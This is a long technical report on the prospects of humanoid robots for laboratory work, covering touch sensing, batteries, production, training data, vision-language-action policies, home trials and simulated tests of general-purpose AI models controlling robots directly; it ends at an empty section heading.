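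Brooks also doubts that robots are learning the right kind of thing. A robot's learned policy usually responds only to current sensor readings. He suspects that people instead follow a plan, such as finding a cap, seating it and turning it, and use touch to adjust each step. He thinks that even minimally dexterous humanoids are more than ten years from being profitable. In the essay, he discloses a commercial interest, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and has met investors who prefer humanoids.

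Several readers objected in the comments. One pointed out that sceptics had made a similar argument about language models, which learned to write well without seeing or touching the things they wrote about. The comparison is good, but the same reader conceded that those models had the whole internet to learn from and that no comparable store of hand movements exists. Another reader mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's and that she couldn't, for example, pick the right object out of a bag without looking.

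A third reader suggested that robots could learn to use other signals in place of touch. Brooks did not object and said he was criticizing training on ordinary video alone.

The match experiment is weaker evidence for Brooks's conclusion than it first appears, because the woman did light the match, in about 28 seconds. A robot that takes four times as long as a person could still be very useful for an experiment that runs overnight. Brooks replied to a similar comment that speed wasn't his point and that robots trained this way would not learn the tasks at all. The experiment doesn't show that, since the woman succeeded, though slowly. But she had a lifetime of practice with working fingertips, which a robot trained on video lacks.

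Figure has since shown robots that do use touch. *Introducing Helix 02* presents the company's latest control software and shows a Figure 03 unscrewing a bottle cap, picking a single pill from an organiser, pushing 5 ml out of a syringe and taking small metal parts from a cluttered box. The software uses readings from the fingertips and palm cameras. Figure says that nobody was controlling the robots remotely, and that robots relying on vision alone cannot do such tasks. Figure in effect agrees with Brooks that touch matters but disagrees that useful dexterity is far off.

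The demonstrations are encouraging because handling a syringe and a bottle cap is close to real laboratory work. But Figure gives no success rates and doesn't state how close the syringe came to 5 ml. In a syringe with a 12 mm bore, stopping the plunger a millimetre early leaves out 0.11 ml, an error of about 2%, which would be too large for many assays. Figure also doesn't report how the same robot performed with its touch sensors switched off. A convincing test would use caps and syringes the robot had never handled, over hundreds of attempts, with and without touch sensing.

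Academic groups are working on the shortage of touch data. At MIT, Pulkit Agrawal's group attached a robot hand to a glove so that the wearer's fingers move the robot's. The wearer feels forces through the joints while the robot hand records what it touches. Brooks praised the work but thinks it captures only a small part of what people feel. He seems right that rich touch makes hands more capable, but his ten-year estimate is much less certain now that companies are building touch sensors into robots they intend to produce in the thousands.

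### Batteries

Running time is the battery's energy divided by the robot's average power. Figure's *F.03 Battery Development* reports a 2.3 kWh battery and a running time of five hours, which implies an average power of 460 watts, about as much as a powerful desktop computer uses. The H2 runs for three hours on less than half the energy. Heavy work shortens these times. Atlas's maker estimates four hours, but two for heavy lifting.

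For experiments that last days, recharging matters as much as battery capacity. The Figure 03 charges at 2 kW by standing on a pad, and a full charge takes at least 70 minutes. It could therefore work about 81% of the time. The mobile robot at Liverpool worked for 90% of its eight-day run. Atlas could in theory do better because it changes its own battery in three minutes. A battery recharges in an hour and a half, so one spare is enough to keep the robot running.

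Many biological experiments include long waits, when a robot could charge without losing time. Charging still needs to be planned, because if the battery runs low while cells are sitting in trypsin, the robot can't leave them for an hour to recharge.

### Onboard computing

A robot's onboard computer has to keep the robot balanced even if the network connection fails. The Jetson T5000, an Nvidia module in the H2 Plus, has 128 GB of memory and can read from it at 273 GB per second. That speed limits how large a model can run on board, because the computer has to read all of a conventional neural network's weights (the numbers learned in training) for each output.

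A policy with seven billion weights, each taking up half a byte, fills 3.5 GB. The module can run it at most 78 times a second, which is fast enough for many arm movements. A 100 GB model could produce fewer than three outputs a second, and the largest general-purpose models wouldn't fit. Designers therefore tend to split the work among networks of different sizes. Figure's smallest network, which handles balance, runs 1,000 times a second, while larger networks plan more slowly.

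A robot could use a much larger model over Wi-Fi, but the connection is too slow and unreliable for catching a falling tube, though good enough for choosing the next step of a protocol. Basic versions of the robots also leave out much of the onboard computing hardware. The G1 has an ordinary eight-core processor, and only the research version adds a computing module. Tesla plans to put its more powerful AI5 chip into Optimus in 2027.

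### Spills, solvents and cold

Atlas is rated IP67, meaning that its casing keeps out dust and survives a short time under water. The rating doesn't cover acetone, strong acid or bleach, which can attack seals and plastics that water doesn't damage. Silicone, a common material for soft robot fingertips, swells in solvents such as toluene. None of the published specifications for Atlas, Figure 03 or Unitree's robots lists a solvent-resistance rating.

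Atlas works between −20 °C and 40 °C, so it can operate at the temperatures of a cold room or a cell incubator but can't reach into a −80 °C freezer for long. The Figure 03 wears washable textiles that people can remove without tools. These suit a kitchen, but cloth can soak up a spill or shed fibres near a cell culture. The G1 and H2 cool their motors with air, which is a disadvantage for sterile work because a fan could disturb the flow of clean air that protects an open dish.

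Laboratories could solve some of these problems with gloves and overalls, as they do for people, but a glove thick enough to resist solvents would also make the fingertip sensors less sensitive.

### How many robots companies are making

On 21 October 2026, Tesla announced that it had started making Optimus on a high-volume line in Fremont, California. Tesla calls the robots its first "production-quality bots" in a post that ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026) reproduces. Most of the equipment for making a million robots a year is in place, but Elon Musk expects it to take a year or longer to reach that rate, according to Owens (2026), in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*.

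Tesla did not say how many robots it had built. Lambert relayed a September report of several hundred a week, presumably from an earlier line. Tesla plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks at its Optimus Academy, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*. At 400 a week, building that many would take 25 to 50 weeks. Lambert's *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (2026) reports that Musk now expects to supply other companies in late 2027, citing problems with the hands, durability and AI.

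Unitree is well ahead in robots delivered. It reportedly built 5,716 humanoids in 2025 and shipped 5,511. Boston Dynamics started producing Atlas in January 2026, and its parent company, Hyundai, plans to be able to make 30,000 a year by 2028. UBTech, another Chinese maker, opened a factory in September 2026 designed to make more than 10,000 a year.

Output can be far below capacity, though. Figure described its first line as able to make up to 12,000 robots a year, but just over 350 Figure 03s had left the factory by April 2026. The totals also combine very different machines. A G1 is the height of a small child and comes without hands, so a thousand of them would add much less laboratory labour than a thousand robots with dexterous hands.

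### Shortages of parts

Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and Musk says the slowest of them to arrive will set the pace of production. Hands are an obvious candidate for the slowest part because their small custom gears have few other buyers and durable robot fingers aren't available off the shelf in large numbers.

Actuators are another limit. An actuator is the unit that moves a joint, usually a motor with gears, bearings and a sensor that measures the joint's angle. The H2 Plus has 31 powered joints in its body and 22 in each hand, or 75 in all. Building robots with that many joints at Tesla's target rate of 20,000 a week would take 1.5 million actuators a week. In September, Tesla approved three Chinese companies, Tuopu, Joyson and Sanhua, as mass-production suppliers for Optimus. Figure makes its own actuators because, it says, no supply chain for humanoids existed.

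Most of these motors contain permanent magnets, and the strongest ones use rare-earth metals such as neodymium. A stronger magnet lets a motor of the same size produce more turning force, which matters most in fingers and wrists, where a larger motor won't fit. China dominates the production of these magnets and restricts their export. *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, lists the restrictions among Tesla's unsolved problems. Companies could use weaker magnets, but the hands would probably become bulkier or less powerful.

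### Why research needs fewer robots

These shortages matter more to industry than to science. A factory needs about one robot for every workstation it wants to automate, whereas a single robot that completes a new experiment produces a result that everyone can use. If a hundred universities each bought 50 humanoids, the total would be 5,000, fewer than Unitree shipped in 2025. Even the 2,000 robots planned in Tokyo are well under half of Unitree's shipments that year.

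Price isn't much of an obstacle either. MIT's quote of $60,000 for a research G1 with hands is less than many laboratories pay for a single instrument. Park Sang-soo of the Korea Institute for Industrial Economics and Trade said it's unclear how much demand there will be for all the humanoids companies plan to build, so researchers may find them easier to get.

For now, researchers have more trouble getting suitable robots than getting enough of them. Tesla keeps Optimus for itself, and this year's Atlas robots have all gone to Hyundai and Google DeepMind or are on their way there. Most university groups must therefore choose from the robots on open sale, and the cheaper ones usually have simple hands or none. Some groups will be better off putting a good hand on an ordinary robot arm. That setup couldn't move around the laboratory, but it would let them start working on caps, syringes and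 tubing now.

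## How robots learn to handle objects

Even a good hand needs a policy to control it, and policies for handling objects have developed more slowly than those for walking. A humanoid that can dance may still fail to fold a towel. One reason is that engineers can simulate walking quite accurately, so robots can easily practise it in simulation, while folding towels, screwing on caps and pouring liquids are much harder to simulate.

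### Why walking came first

Robots usually learn to walk by reinforcement learning, gradually shifting towards movements that earn a higher numerical reward. They fall constantly at first. Claru, a company that sells training data, notes in its guide *Humanoid Robots* that so many falls could damage a real machine. Falls in a simulator do no harm, and a computer can run many copies of the robot at once.

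However, simulated physics never exactly matches the real world, and a policy that has practised on only one simulated floor may slip on a real one. Engineers therefore vary the physics at random, a technique called domain randomisation. Each copy of the robot gets its own friction, slopes and unexpected shoves, and often slightly different masses and motor strengths as well. Training then looks for the policy weights *θ* that give the highest average reward:

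*J*(*θ*) = E[ Σ *γ*ᵗ *r*ₜ ]

Here *r*ₜ is the reward at time step *t*, and *γ* is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count a little less. E is the average over all the random physics settings. The policy has to produce movements that work across the whole range of settings, and if the range is wide enough, the real robot's physics will fall inside it.

The balance network in Helix 02, the control software behind the syringe and bottle-cap videos, learned this way. Figure converted more than 1,000 hours of recorded human motion into movements of the robot's joints, then trained the network to follow them while staying upright. The network trained entirely in simulation, with more than 200,000 copies running in parallel. Even at real-time speed, an hour of training would provide almost 23 years of practice. The finished network has only ten million weights and replaced 109,504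 lines of handwritten code.

Walking suits simulation because there is little to model besides the robot's own body, which its maker knows well, and the contact between its feet and the floor. Walking also tolerates small errors far better than pipetting does, because a robot whose foot lands a centimetre off target can correct with its next step.

### Why contact, liquids and cloth are harder

Many simulators handle contact by letting two solid objects overlap slightly and pushing them apart with an imaginary spring. If the spring has a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, a finger that presses on a cap with 10 newtons sinks a millimetre into it, which is more than the clearance in many screw threads. A spring 100 times stiffer reduces the overlap to a hundredth of a millimetre, but it vibrates ten times as fast, so the computer has to calculate about ten times as many steps per simulated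 second. Even then, whether a real cap jams depends on details of its shape and friction that nobody has measured.

Liquids have no fixed shape, so a simulator has to divide them into small cells or particles. Halving the width of the cells multiplies their number by eight and usually requires shorter time steps. Coarse simulations also miss some effects in pipetting, such as the drop that clings to a tip because of surface tension.

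Cloth, gloves and tubing can bend in countless ways. Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* notes that a towel has no fixed shape to memorise and no single correct place to grip, and that a slight slip of one finger can make it bunch up or fall.

Simulation is still useful for handling solid objects. *Scalable Sim to Real Learning for General Purpose Humanoid Skills*, a Carnegie Mellon dissertation, describes humanoids that learned in simulation to walk up to objects, grasp them, carry them and put them down, using only their onboard sensors. A second system in the same work learned to open a variety of real doors. In simulation, a robot might therefore learn to open an incubator well before it could learn to pour.

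### From camera images to movements

For most other handling tasks, developers train robots to imitate examples. Many now use a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network trained on robot data that takes images and an instruction and outputs movements. The term comes from Google's RT-2, released in July 2023. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* describes a test in which researchers put a can of Coca-Cola near photographs of celebrities and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift. It did, although she wasn't in its robot training data, because Google had started from a model trained on web images and text that already connected her name with her face.

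Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) presents a later VLA from an American start-up. It controls a robot in a repeating cycle.

1. The model receives camera images, an instruction such as "clean the bedroom" and the joint state, which is the current position of each joint. It converts all of these into lists of numbers that one network can process together.
2. The main network writes the next subtask in words, such as "pick up the pillow."
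3. A smaller network called the action expert, with 300 million weights, turns the subtask and the other inputs into a block of movements. Each block has 50 steps and lasts one second, and every step contains a command for each joint.
4. The motors carry out the movements, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle starts again.

For a robot with 35 controllable joints, a block of this length would contain 1,750 numbers. Predicting movements in blocks makes them smoother, and the large network doesn't have to run for every step. But a robot that finishes each block before using new images can take up to a second to react to a slipping tube. Engineers can shorten the delay by having the robot carry out only the first part of each block before computing a new one.

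Rodney Brooks has complained that learned policies respond only to current sensor readings, which is true of many vision-language-action models (VLAs). In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced one with short-term and long-term memory, which it says can handle complex tasks lasting more than ten minutes.

### How flow matching turns noise into movement

The simplest way to train a policy on examples is regression, which penalises the squared difference between the predicted movement and the demonstrated one. It can fail badly when there are two good ways to do something. Suppose half the demonstrators move a hand past a flask on the left (−1) and half on the right (+1). The prediction with the smallest average squared error is 0, which sends the hand into the flask.

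The action expert in π0.5 uses a method called flow matching, which can learn both routes without averaging them. Let *A* be a demonstrated block of movements and *ε* a block of random noise of the same size. During training, the computer picks a random number *τ* between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

*A*_τ = *τA* + (1 − *τ*)*ε*

When *τ* is 0, the mixture is pure noise, and when *τ* is 1, it is the demonstration. As *τ* grows, the mixture moves along a straight line in the direction *A* − *ε*. The network *v* receives the mixture, the value of *τ* and the robot's observations *o*, meaning its images, instruction and joint state. It then has to predict the direction. The training loss is its average squared error:

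*L*(*θ*) = E‖*v*_θ(*A*_τ, *τ*, *o*) − (*A* − *ε*)‖²

In the flask example, a block is one number. If the demonstration is 1, the noise is −0.5 and *τ* is 0.4, the mixture is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−0.5), or 0.1. The correct direction is 1 − (−0.5), or 1.5. If the network predicts 1.2, the loss is (1.5 − 1.2)², or 0.09, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

When the robot is working, it has no demonstration to mix in. It starts from fresh noise and repeatedly moves a short way in the direction that the network predicts. With ten steps, each update is:

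*A*_τ₊₀.₁ = *A*_τ + 0.1 × *v*_θ(*A*_τ, *τ*, *o*)

If the noise in the flask example starts at 0.6, a perfectly trained network first lowers it to about 0.42, because both routes are still quite likely, and then raises it to 1. If the noise starts at −0.6, the result is −1. The random starting point determines which side the hand takes, and the hand misses the flask either way. Each block requires ten runs of the action expert, which is a good reason to keep that network small.

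### A slow network and a fast one

Figure's humanoids divide the work differently. *Helix* describes the first version of the company's software, which used two neural networks to control the head, torso, arms and fingers. The larger network, with seven billion weights, interpreted the scene and the instruction seven to nine times a second and condensed everything relevant to the task into one list of numbers. The smaller, with 80 million weights, combined the latest list with newer images and sent movement commands 200 times a second.

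If the large network runs eight times a second, the small one issues 25 commands for each list it receives, most of them based on a slightly outdated reading of the scene. Figure built the same delay into training so that the small network would learn to cope with it. The small network also estimates what percentage of its task is complete, which makes it easier to start the next task at the right moment.

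Figure trained this version with ordinary regression, so flow matching isn't essential for dexterous work. Regression averages the demonstrations, which does little harm if the people recording them all do a task in much the same way. Physical Intelligence has kept the action expert. Its π0.7 model, released in April 2026, combines a language model of four billion weights with an action expert of 860 million, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. The company considers the model's training more important than its architecture.

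### Where the training data comes from

Robots have no internet-scale dataset of movements to learn from, so developers have to make their own data. Each of the four main sources of this data has a different gap.

| Source | Cost | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | High, because every hour needs a robot and an operator | Variety, because robots are hard to take to many places |
| Video of people | Low, because it needs only a person and a camera | Forces, touch and commands for the robot's own joints |
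| Simulation | Low for each hour, once someone has built the simulator | Accurate contact, liquids and soft materials |
| The robot's own practice | Robot time, repairs, and a way to reset the scene and score each attempt | Successes to learn from, if the robot starts out too unskilled |

Teleoperation gives the most direct examples because it records the robot's own movements. Figure trained the first version of Helix on about 500 hours of teleoperation. Figure says this was enough to teach a general grasping skill that works on thousands of different objects, but recording a similar amount for every new skill would be slow and expensive.

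Video of people is much easier to collect than robot examples. *Humanoid Policy ∼ Human Policy* (2025) describes a policy trained on examples from both people and robots. The researchers expressed human hand movements and robot movements in the same form, then converted the policy's output into robot commands. Adding the human examples to a smaller set of robot examples made the policy more robust and better at coping with new conditions.

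Human video may work best for a model that has already trained on varied robot data. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that skills began to transfer from people to robots only after the model had trained on enough different robots, places and tasks. In one test, the robot data showed how to put eggs in cartons, but only the human videos showed how to sort them by colour. With sufficiently varied robot training, human video nearly doubled performance on tasks like this one.

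Video alone can be enough for simpler skills. Figure's *Project Go-Big* reports that Helix learned to walk through cluttered homes to places such as the fridge after training only on video from people's point of view. But the policy only had to output the robot's speed and direction, while other software moved the legs. Video suits this kind of learning because it shows the whole route a person takes through a room.

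Figure now collects human video through a phone app, paying people to film themselves doing chores and jobs. Figure's *Introducing Index* reports 16 million uploaded videos and $15 million in payments, or about 94 cents a video. Half an hour of video arrives every second, which is 43,200 hours a day. To match this by teleoperation, Figure would need 5,400 robots, each with an operator, working eight hours a day.

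Before that video is used for training, software rejects poor recordings and near-duplicates, and people check for fraud. The remaining clips then receive written descriptions. Every 1,000 hours collected contain 373 different tasks and 116 places. Figure lists homes, restaurants, logistics centres, factories and offices among the places but doesn't mention laboratories. A robot trained on Index may therefore have learned from many clips of bottles and drawers but few of pipettes.

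Practice can supply what these recordings leave out, including the robot's own mistakes and how to recover from them. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a faster way for a VLA to learn precise tasks by reinforcement learning on a real robot. This method should suit some laboratory tasks well because instruments can score each attempt. For example, a balance can measure the error in every pour, though a person or machine still has to empty the beaker between attempts.

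### How performance grows with data

If more data improves robots in a predictable way, companies can estimate what a larger dataset will buy them. NVIDIA's *EgoScale* (2026) reports such a pattern for a VLA that trained on 20,854 hours of human video, more than 20 times as much as earlier efforts. The researchers measured validation loss, which is the model's prediction error on examples that they had kept out of training. It followed a log-linear law:

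*L* = *a* − *b* ln *D*

Here *D* is the number of hours of data, and *a* and *b* are constants. Every doubling of the data lowers the loss by *b* ln 2, or about 0.69*b*. Going from 1,000 hours to 20,000 would therefore lower the loss as much as going from 20,000 to 400,000. People upload 400,000 hours of raw video to Index in under ten days. The law can't hold indefinitely because the loss can't fall below zero, but the study found no need for a different curve in the range it tested.

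*EgoScale* found that validation loss correlated strongly with performance on real robots, which is some evidence that lower prediction error makes a robot better at its job but doesn't guarantee it. Figure has run a similar test on Index, but the reported results cover only prediction error. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes four models of the same size trained on different amounts of video, the largest amount being eight times the smallest. The loss fell as the data grew, and Figure's prediction for the largest dataset was off by only 0.54%. An eightfold range is just three doublings, which is a fairly short trend to extrapolate from, but Figure is confident enough to have committed $3.5 billion to computing power for Helix.

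The variety of the data matters as well as the amount. Physical Intelligence trained versions of π0.5 without some of its data sources and told each one to put particular objects into a drawer. With objects unlike those in the training data, the full model succeeded 94% of the time. The success rate fell to 74% without web images and text, probably because the model recognised fewer of the objects. It fell to 49% without data from other types of robot, and to 31% without recordings of stationary arms in many homes. All these versions had about 400 hours of data from robots like the one in the test.

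The number of training environments also mattered. After training in about 100 environments, π0.5 did nearly as well in a new one as a version trained in that environment. By analogy, 1,000 hours of recordings from many laboratories would probably be more useful for training a general laboratory robot than 1,000 hours from a single laboratory.

The more recent π0.7 shows signs of combining skills that it learned separately. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that the model used unfamiliar kitchen appliances, folded laundry with a robot for which the company had no laundry-folding data, and matched models trained specially for individual tasks. These are the company's own results, and the company describes the ability to combine skills as only beginning to appear. If the ability becomes reliable, it would be very useful in research, because a new protocol is often a new sequence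 of familiar movements.

### Tests in unfamiliar homes

Unfamiliar homes are a good test of whether a robot has learned a skill or just memorised a room. When Physical Intelligence introduced π0.5 in April 2025, it put wheeled robots with arms into homes that were not in the training data and asked them to put away dishes, make beds, clear bedroom floors and wipe up a spill with a sponge. The robots could do these jobs and kept going when people interfered, but they often made mistakes, both in choosing what to do next and in their movements.

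Figure's early demonstrations of Helix 02 gave less evidence about how robots perform in new places, because Helix 02 had trained on data from the places where it would work. In one video, a robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher in 61 consecutive actions over four minutes, without human help. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* points out that Figure gave no error rate and did not say how many attempts the video took. Figure's *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy* describes how Helix 02 learned new chores, such as spraying and wiping a table, when Figure added more data.

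Figure published a much more informative test of the successor, Helix 2.5, on 17 September 2026. Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, wrote that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had collected no data in any of them. The robots had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, fold four towels and put them away, or make a bed.

Figure set strict scoring rules in advance. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that a robot had to complete the whole task and that a trial counted as a failure if a person stepped in for safety. The robot had three minutes to fold a towel so that its four corners were within an inch of touching. Figure also kept the test toys, towels and bedding out of the task training data, using an AI model and then human reviewers to check for overlap.

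To measure the effect of human video, Figure compared two policies with the same architecture and the same training data for each chore. One started from random weights, while the other was first trained broadly on Index, a stage called pretraining. 박's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026) reproduces the counts from Figure's chart.

| Task | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|
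| Folding towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making a bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text reports an overall increase from 9% to 56%, though the first number is 8.3% when calculated from the counts. With 420 trials of each policy, chance can't plausibly explain such a large difference.

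The strict scoring understates how well the robots handled individual toys. If each of 14 toys has the same independent chance of reaching the basket, a 40% chance of tidying all of them implies a success rate of about 94% per toy, compared with about 81% for the policy without Index. Human video may therefore have cut the failure rate per toy by roughly two-thirds, from 19% to 6%, which was enough to make complete success eight times as common. Because of the strict scoring, the 56% also isn't directly comparable with the scores for π0.5, which give credit for each part of a task.

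The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from video of people in particular. The weaker policy had no pretraining, whereas Helix 02 started from a model that had already learned from images and text. The experiment therefore shows that pretraining on Index is much better than none, but not that it is better than pretraining on web data or recordings from other robots, which also helped π0.5 a great deal. A third policy that started from an ordinary vision-language model would have helped answer that question. Figure does report that Helix 2.5 did about as well as Helix 02 with half as much data for each task, even though Helix 02 had the advantage of training in the test environments.

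"Zero-shot" in this test means that the homes and objects were new to the robots. Figure had already trained the robots on all three chores elsewhere and made a separate version of the model for each chore. It did not test whether a robot trained to fold towels could make a bed.

Figure designed, ran and scored the test itself, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* reports that the results have not been independently peer reviewed. But the company published about four hours of video from the homes, and it is unlikely to have invented a success rate as low as 56%. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, Figure cautions that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved.

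The results suggest that a robot could learn a laboratory skill in a few places and then use it in another with different benches and glassware, though someone would still have to record examples of the skill. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a trial service for this kind of training, which the company has offered since 13 October 2026. Customers upload recordings from their own robots, the company fine-tunes its latest model on them, and the robots then receive commands over the internet. A research group with a robot arm and a place on the waiting list could use the service without owning a large computer, but it would need new recordings whenever a protocol required a movement the model couldn't already make.

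## General-purpose AI models that control robots directly

Physical Intelligence's customers need new recordings because its models learn movements from examples. In the autumn of 2026, several research groups found that a model can move a robot without such examples. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in September, can use camera images to choose where a robot's gripper should go next, although OpenAI didn't build it to control robots. Researchers had mostly used earlier language models for planning and left the movements to trained policies or scripted skills. Most of the evidence so far comes from simulations, nearly all of which pause the physics while the model computes its next action.

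### Direct control, programs and shared control

In direct control, the model outputs a position and angle for each gripper, and ordinary geometry software calculates the joint angles. This is the clearest test of what the model can do alone, because it doesn't use a trained robot policy.

The model can instead write a program that sends the movements. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Astra wrote one that played "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" on a simulated piano with two robot hands. The program set 45 joint positions every 0.05 seconds. Astra revised it over 33 attempts in 34 minutes, and the final version scored 0.902 on a scale from 0 to 1, where wrong and missing notes lower the score. A policy trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.886 in the same setup. But when the team moved the tune up two semitones without letting Astra revise the program,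 the score fell to 0.683.

In shared control, a trained policy such as π0.5 proposes movements, and the general-purpose model approves or corrects them. In a looser version, the model only gives the policy a series of subgoals.

### One cycle of direct control

In the main experiments by Zhang and colleagues, Astra starts each cycle with the measured positions of both arms and three camera images, one from the robot's head and one from each wrist. It writes a short note explaining its next move, then gives a target for one or both grippers, including how far to open the jaws. Software rejects targets that the arm can't reach and plans a path to the others. After the arm has moved, Astra receives new images and a measurement of how far the gripper ended up from its target. It gets no depth readings, so it has to judge distances from the images.

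One run shows how this feedback helps. The researchers had reversed the signs of all the coordinates without explaining the change, although the ranges listed in Astra's instructions were reversed too. Astra was trying to pick up some scissors when a wrist camera showed the near edge of the table. It inferred that it had confused forward and back, and changed direction. Later, the gripper stopped before its jaws had fully closed, which suggested they were holding the scissors. Astra lifted them a few millimetres to check, then raised them the rest of the way. The run took 19 calls to the model. Astra succeeded in four of eight such runs, all in scenes it had already solved with normal coordinates.

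### Strong and weak tasks on RoboDojo

RoboDojo is a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. Zhang and colleagues ran Astra 50 times on each task and compared it with the 40 trained policies on the public leaderboard. Astra averaged 22.48% success, 3.14 percentage points above the best policy, DM0.5, but its results varied widely from task to task.

| Simulated task | Astra | Best trained policy for that task |
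|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 60% | 0.7% |
| Arrange digits into the largest number | 60% | 4.7% |
| Line up blocks | 50% | 0% |
| Pour liquid into a cup | 4% | 42% |
| Build a tower | 2% | 78.7% |
| Insert tubes | 0% | 59.3% |

Astra did best on tasks where the main difficulty was understanding the request, and worst on those that required precise or coordinated movement. Its weaker tasks included handling tubes and pouring, which both matter for laboratory work. In one attempt to insert a tube, Astra moved its free arm so that the wrist camera could see a rack hidden behind the tube, a use of idle cameras that its instructions had suggested. However, it did not complete the task in any of its 50 attempts.

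The comparison with trained policies isn't entirely fair. Astra received a written description of each task and its scoring stages, which the policies did not. Nobody outside OpenAI can rule out that Astra's training data included material about the benchmark.

In the same setup, GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 0.88%, and DeepSeek-Flash scored 1.92% on a fifth as many runs. Astra's success therefore can't be due only to the software that carries out the commands.

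### Other general-purpose models

Other models besides Astra have this ability. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on RoboColiseum, another simulated benchmark, which gives partial credit. The table compares their scores out of 100 with those of Paimon, the trained policy at the top of the leaderboard.

| Controller | Following instructions | Spatial reasoning | Manipulation | Overall |
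|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.6 | 82.5 | 46.7 | 76.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.4 | 78.3 | 45.9 | 76.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.5 | 77.7 | 40.0 | 70.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 85.9 | 69.4 | 38.8 | 66.9 |
| Paimon (trained policy) | 89.6 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 77.5 |

The gap between Opus and Astra is too small to mean much, because each model attempted each case only once. Argon also ran at a lower reasoning setting because it responded too slowly at the higher one. The models' shared weakness in manipulation is much clearer. Even the lowest-scoring trained policy that Huang and colleagues list scored 63.2 on manipulation, well above all four models. The researchers attribute most of the failures to a limited understanding of how to grasp and use particular objects. No model scored above 24 on a task that involved pouring out a workpiece.

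### How much depends on the software around the model

Some of Astra's clumsiness came from the harness, the software that shows it the scene and carries out its commands. In *JustRUA*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) started with the harness from the original RoboDojo test and tried one change at a time on 111 simulated runs covering all 42 tasks. They kept the changes that helped most relative to their cost.

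| Harness | Score out of 100 | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.7 | Not reported |
| Keeps every image from the run | 34.7 | $3.76 |
| Also stops each movement after about 0.8 seconds for a new look | 38.0 | $4.94 |
| Also reports the state of the grip | 39.8 | $5.51 |
| Also adds depth estimated from the images | 42.4 | $7.74 |
| Also lets Astra calculate 3D positions in code, with no limit on calls | 50.3 | $12.53 |

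The success rate rose from 22.5% to 43.3% without any robot training. The score for precision tasks more than doubled to 29.1, about level with the best trained policy. This is strong evidence that the first tests underestimated Astra, though the final figures may be slightly too high because Wang and colleagues used the same 111 runs to choose the changes.

Better sensing helped in other tests too. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026), accurate depth maps raised Astra's success rate on four difficult simulated tasks from 47.5% to 67.5%. When Astra had to estimate depth from images, its average error was between 2 and 4 cm in three examples. That distance spans several wells of a 384-well plate, so Astra would need many corrections, or a better sensor, to put a pipette tip in the right well.

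Touch made an even larger difference, which supports Rodney Brooks's view that robots need it. On five simulated tasks involving contact, Astra succeeded 14% of the time with cameras alone, 30% with images from touch sensors, and 50% with the same forces given as numbers in text. But good information didn't always lead to good movements. Zhou and colleagues measured a success rate of only 11.1% on another set of tasks, which were easy to understand but required careful turning and alignment.

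The form of the commands also affects success. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) compares several forms on RoboDojo. Astra succeeded 15.6% of the time when it gave gripper positions, 18.1% when it gave directions and distances, and 9.7% when it gave joint angles. Success rose to 20% when Astra could decide how many movements to make before looking again, and fell to 11.4% when it had to make four each time.

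Tests have given mixed results on whether demonstrations help. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, showing Astra one example from a different layout of the same task lowered its success rate from 22.9% to 17.9%. Zhou and colleagues raised success from 64% to 86% on five other tasks with demonstrations that combined video frames, a written description and the recorded movements, but showing only the first and last frames reduced it to 46%. Demonstrations seem to help most when they include the robot's movements, not just the result.

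In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, the largest gain came from combining demonstrations with more time. Astra first studied the training examples for a task and wrote its own notes and helper programs, then had up to ten times the usual number of movement steps. Success on RoboDojo roughly tripled to 81.9%, mostly because Astra could detect a failed grasp and try again. The robot was simulated, so these retries didn't wear it out as they would a real one. Even in simulation, extra steps didn't help once a cup had spilled.

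### Working with a trained policy

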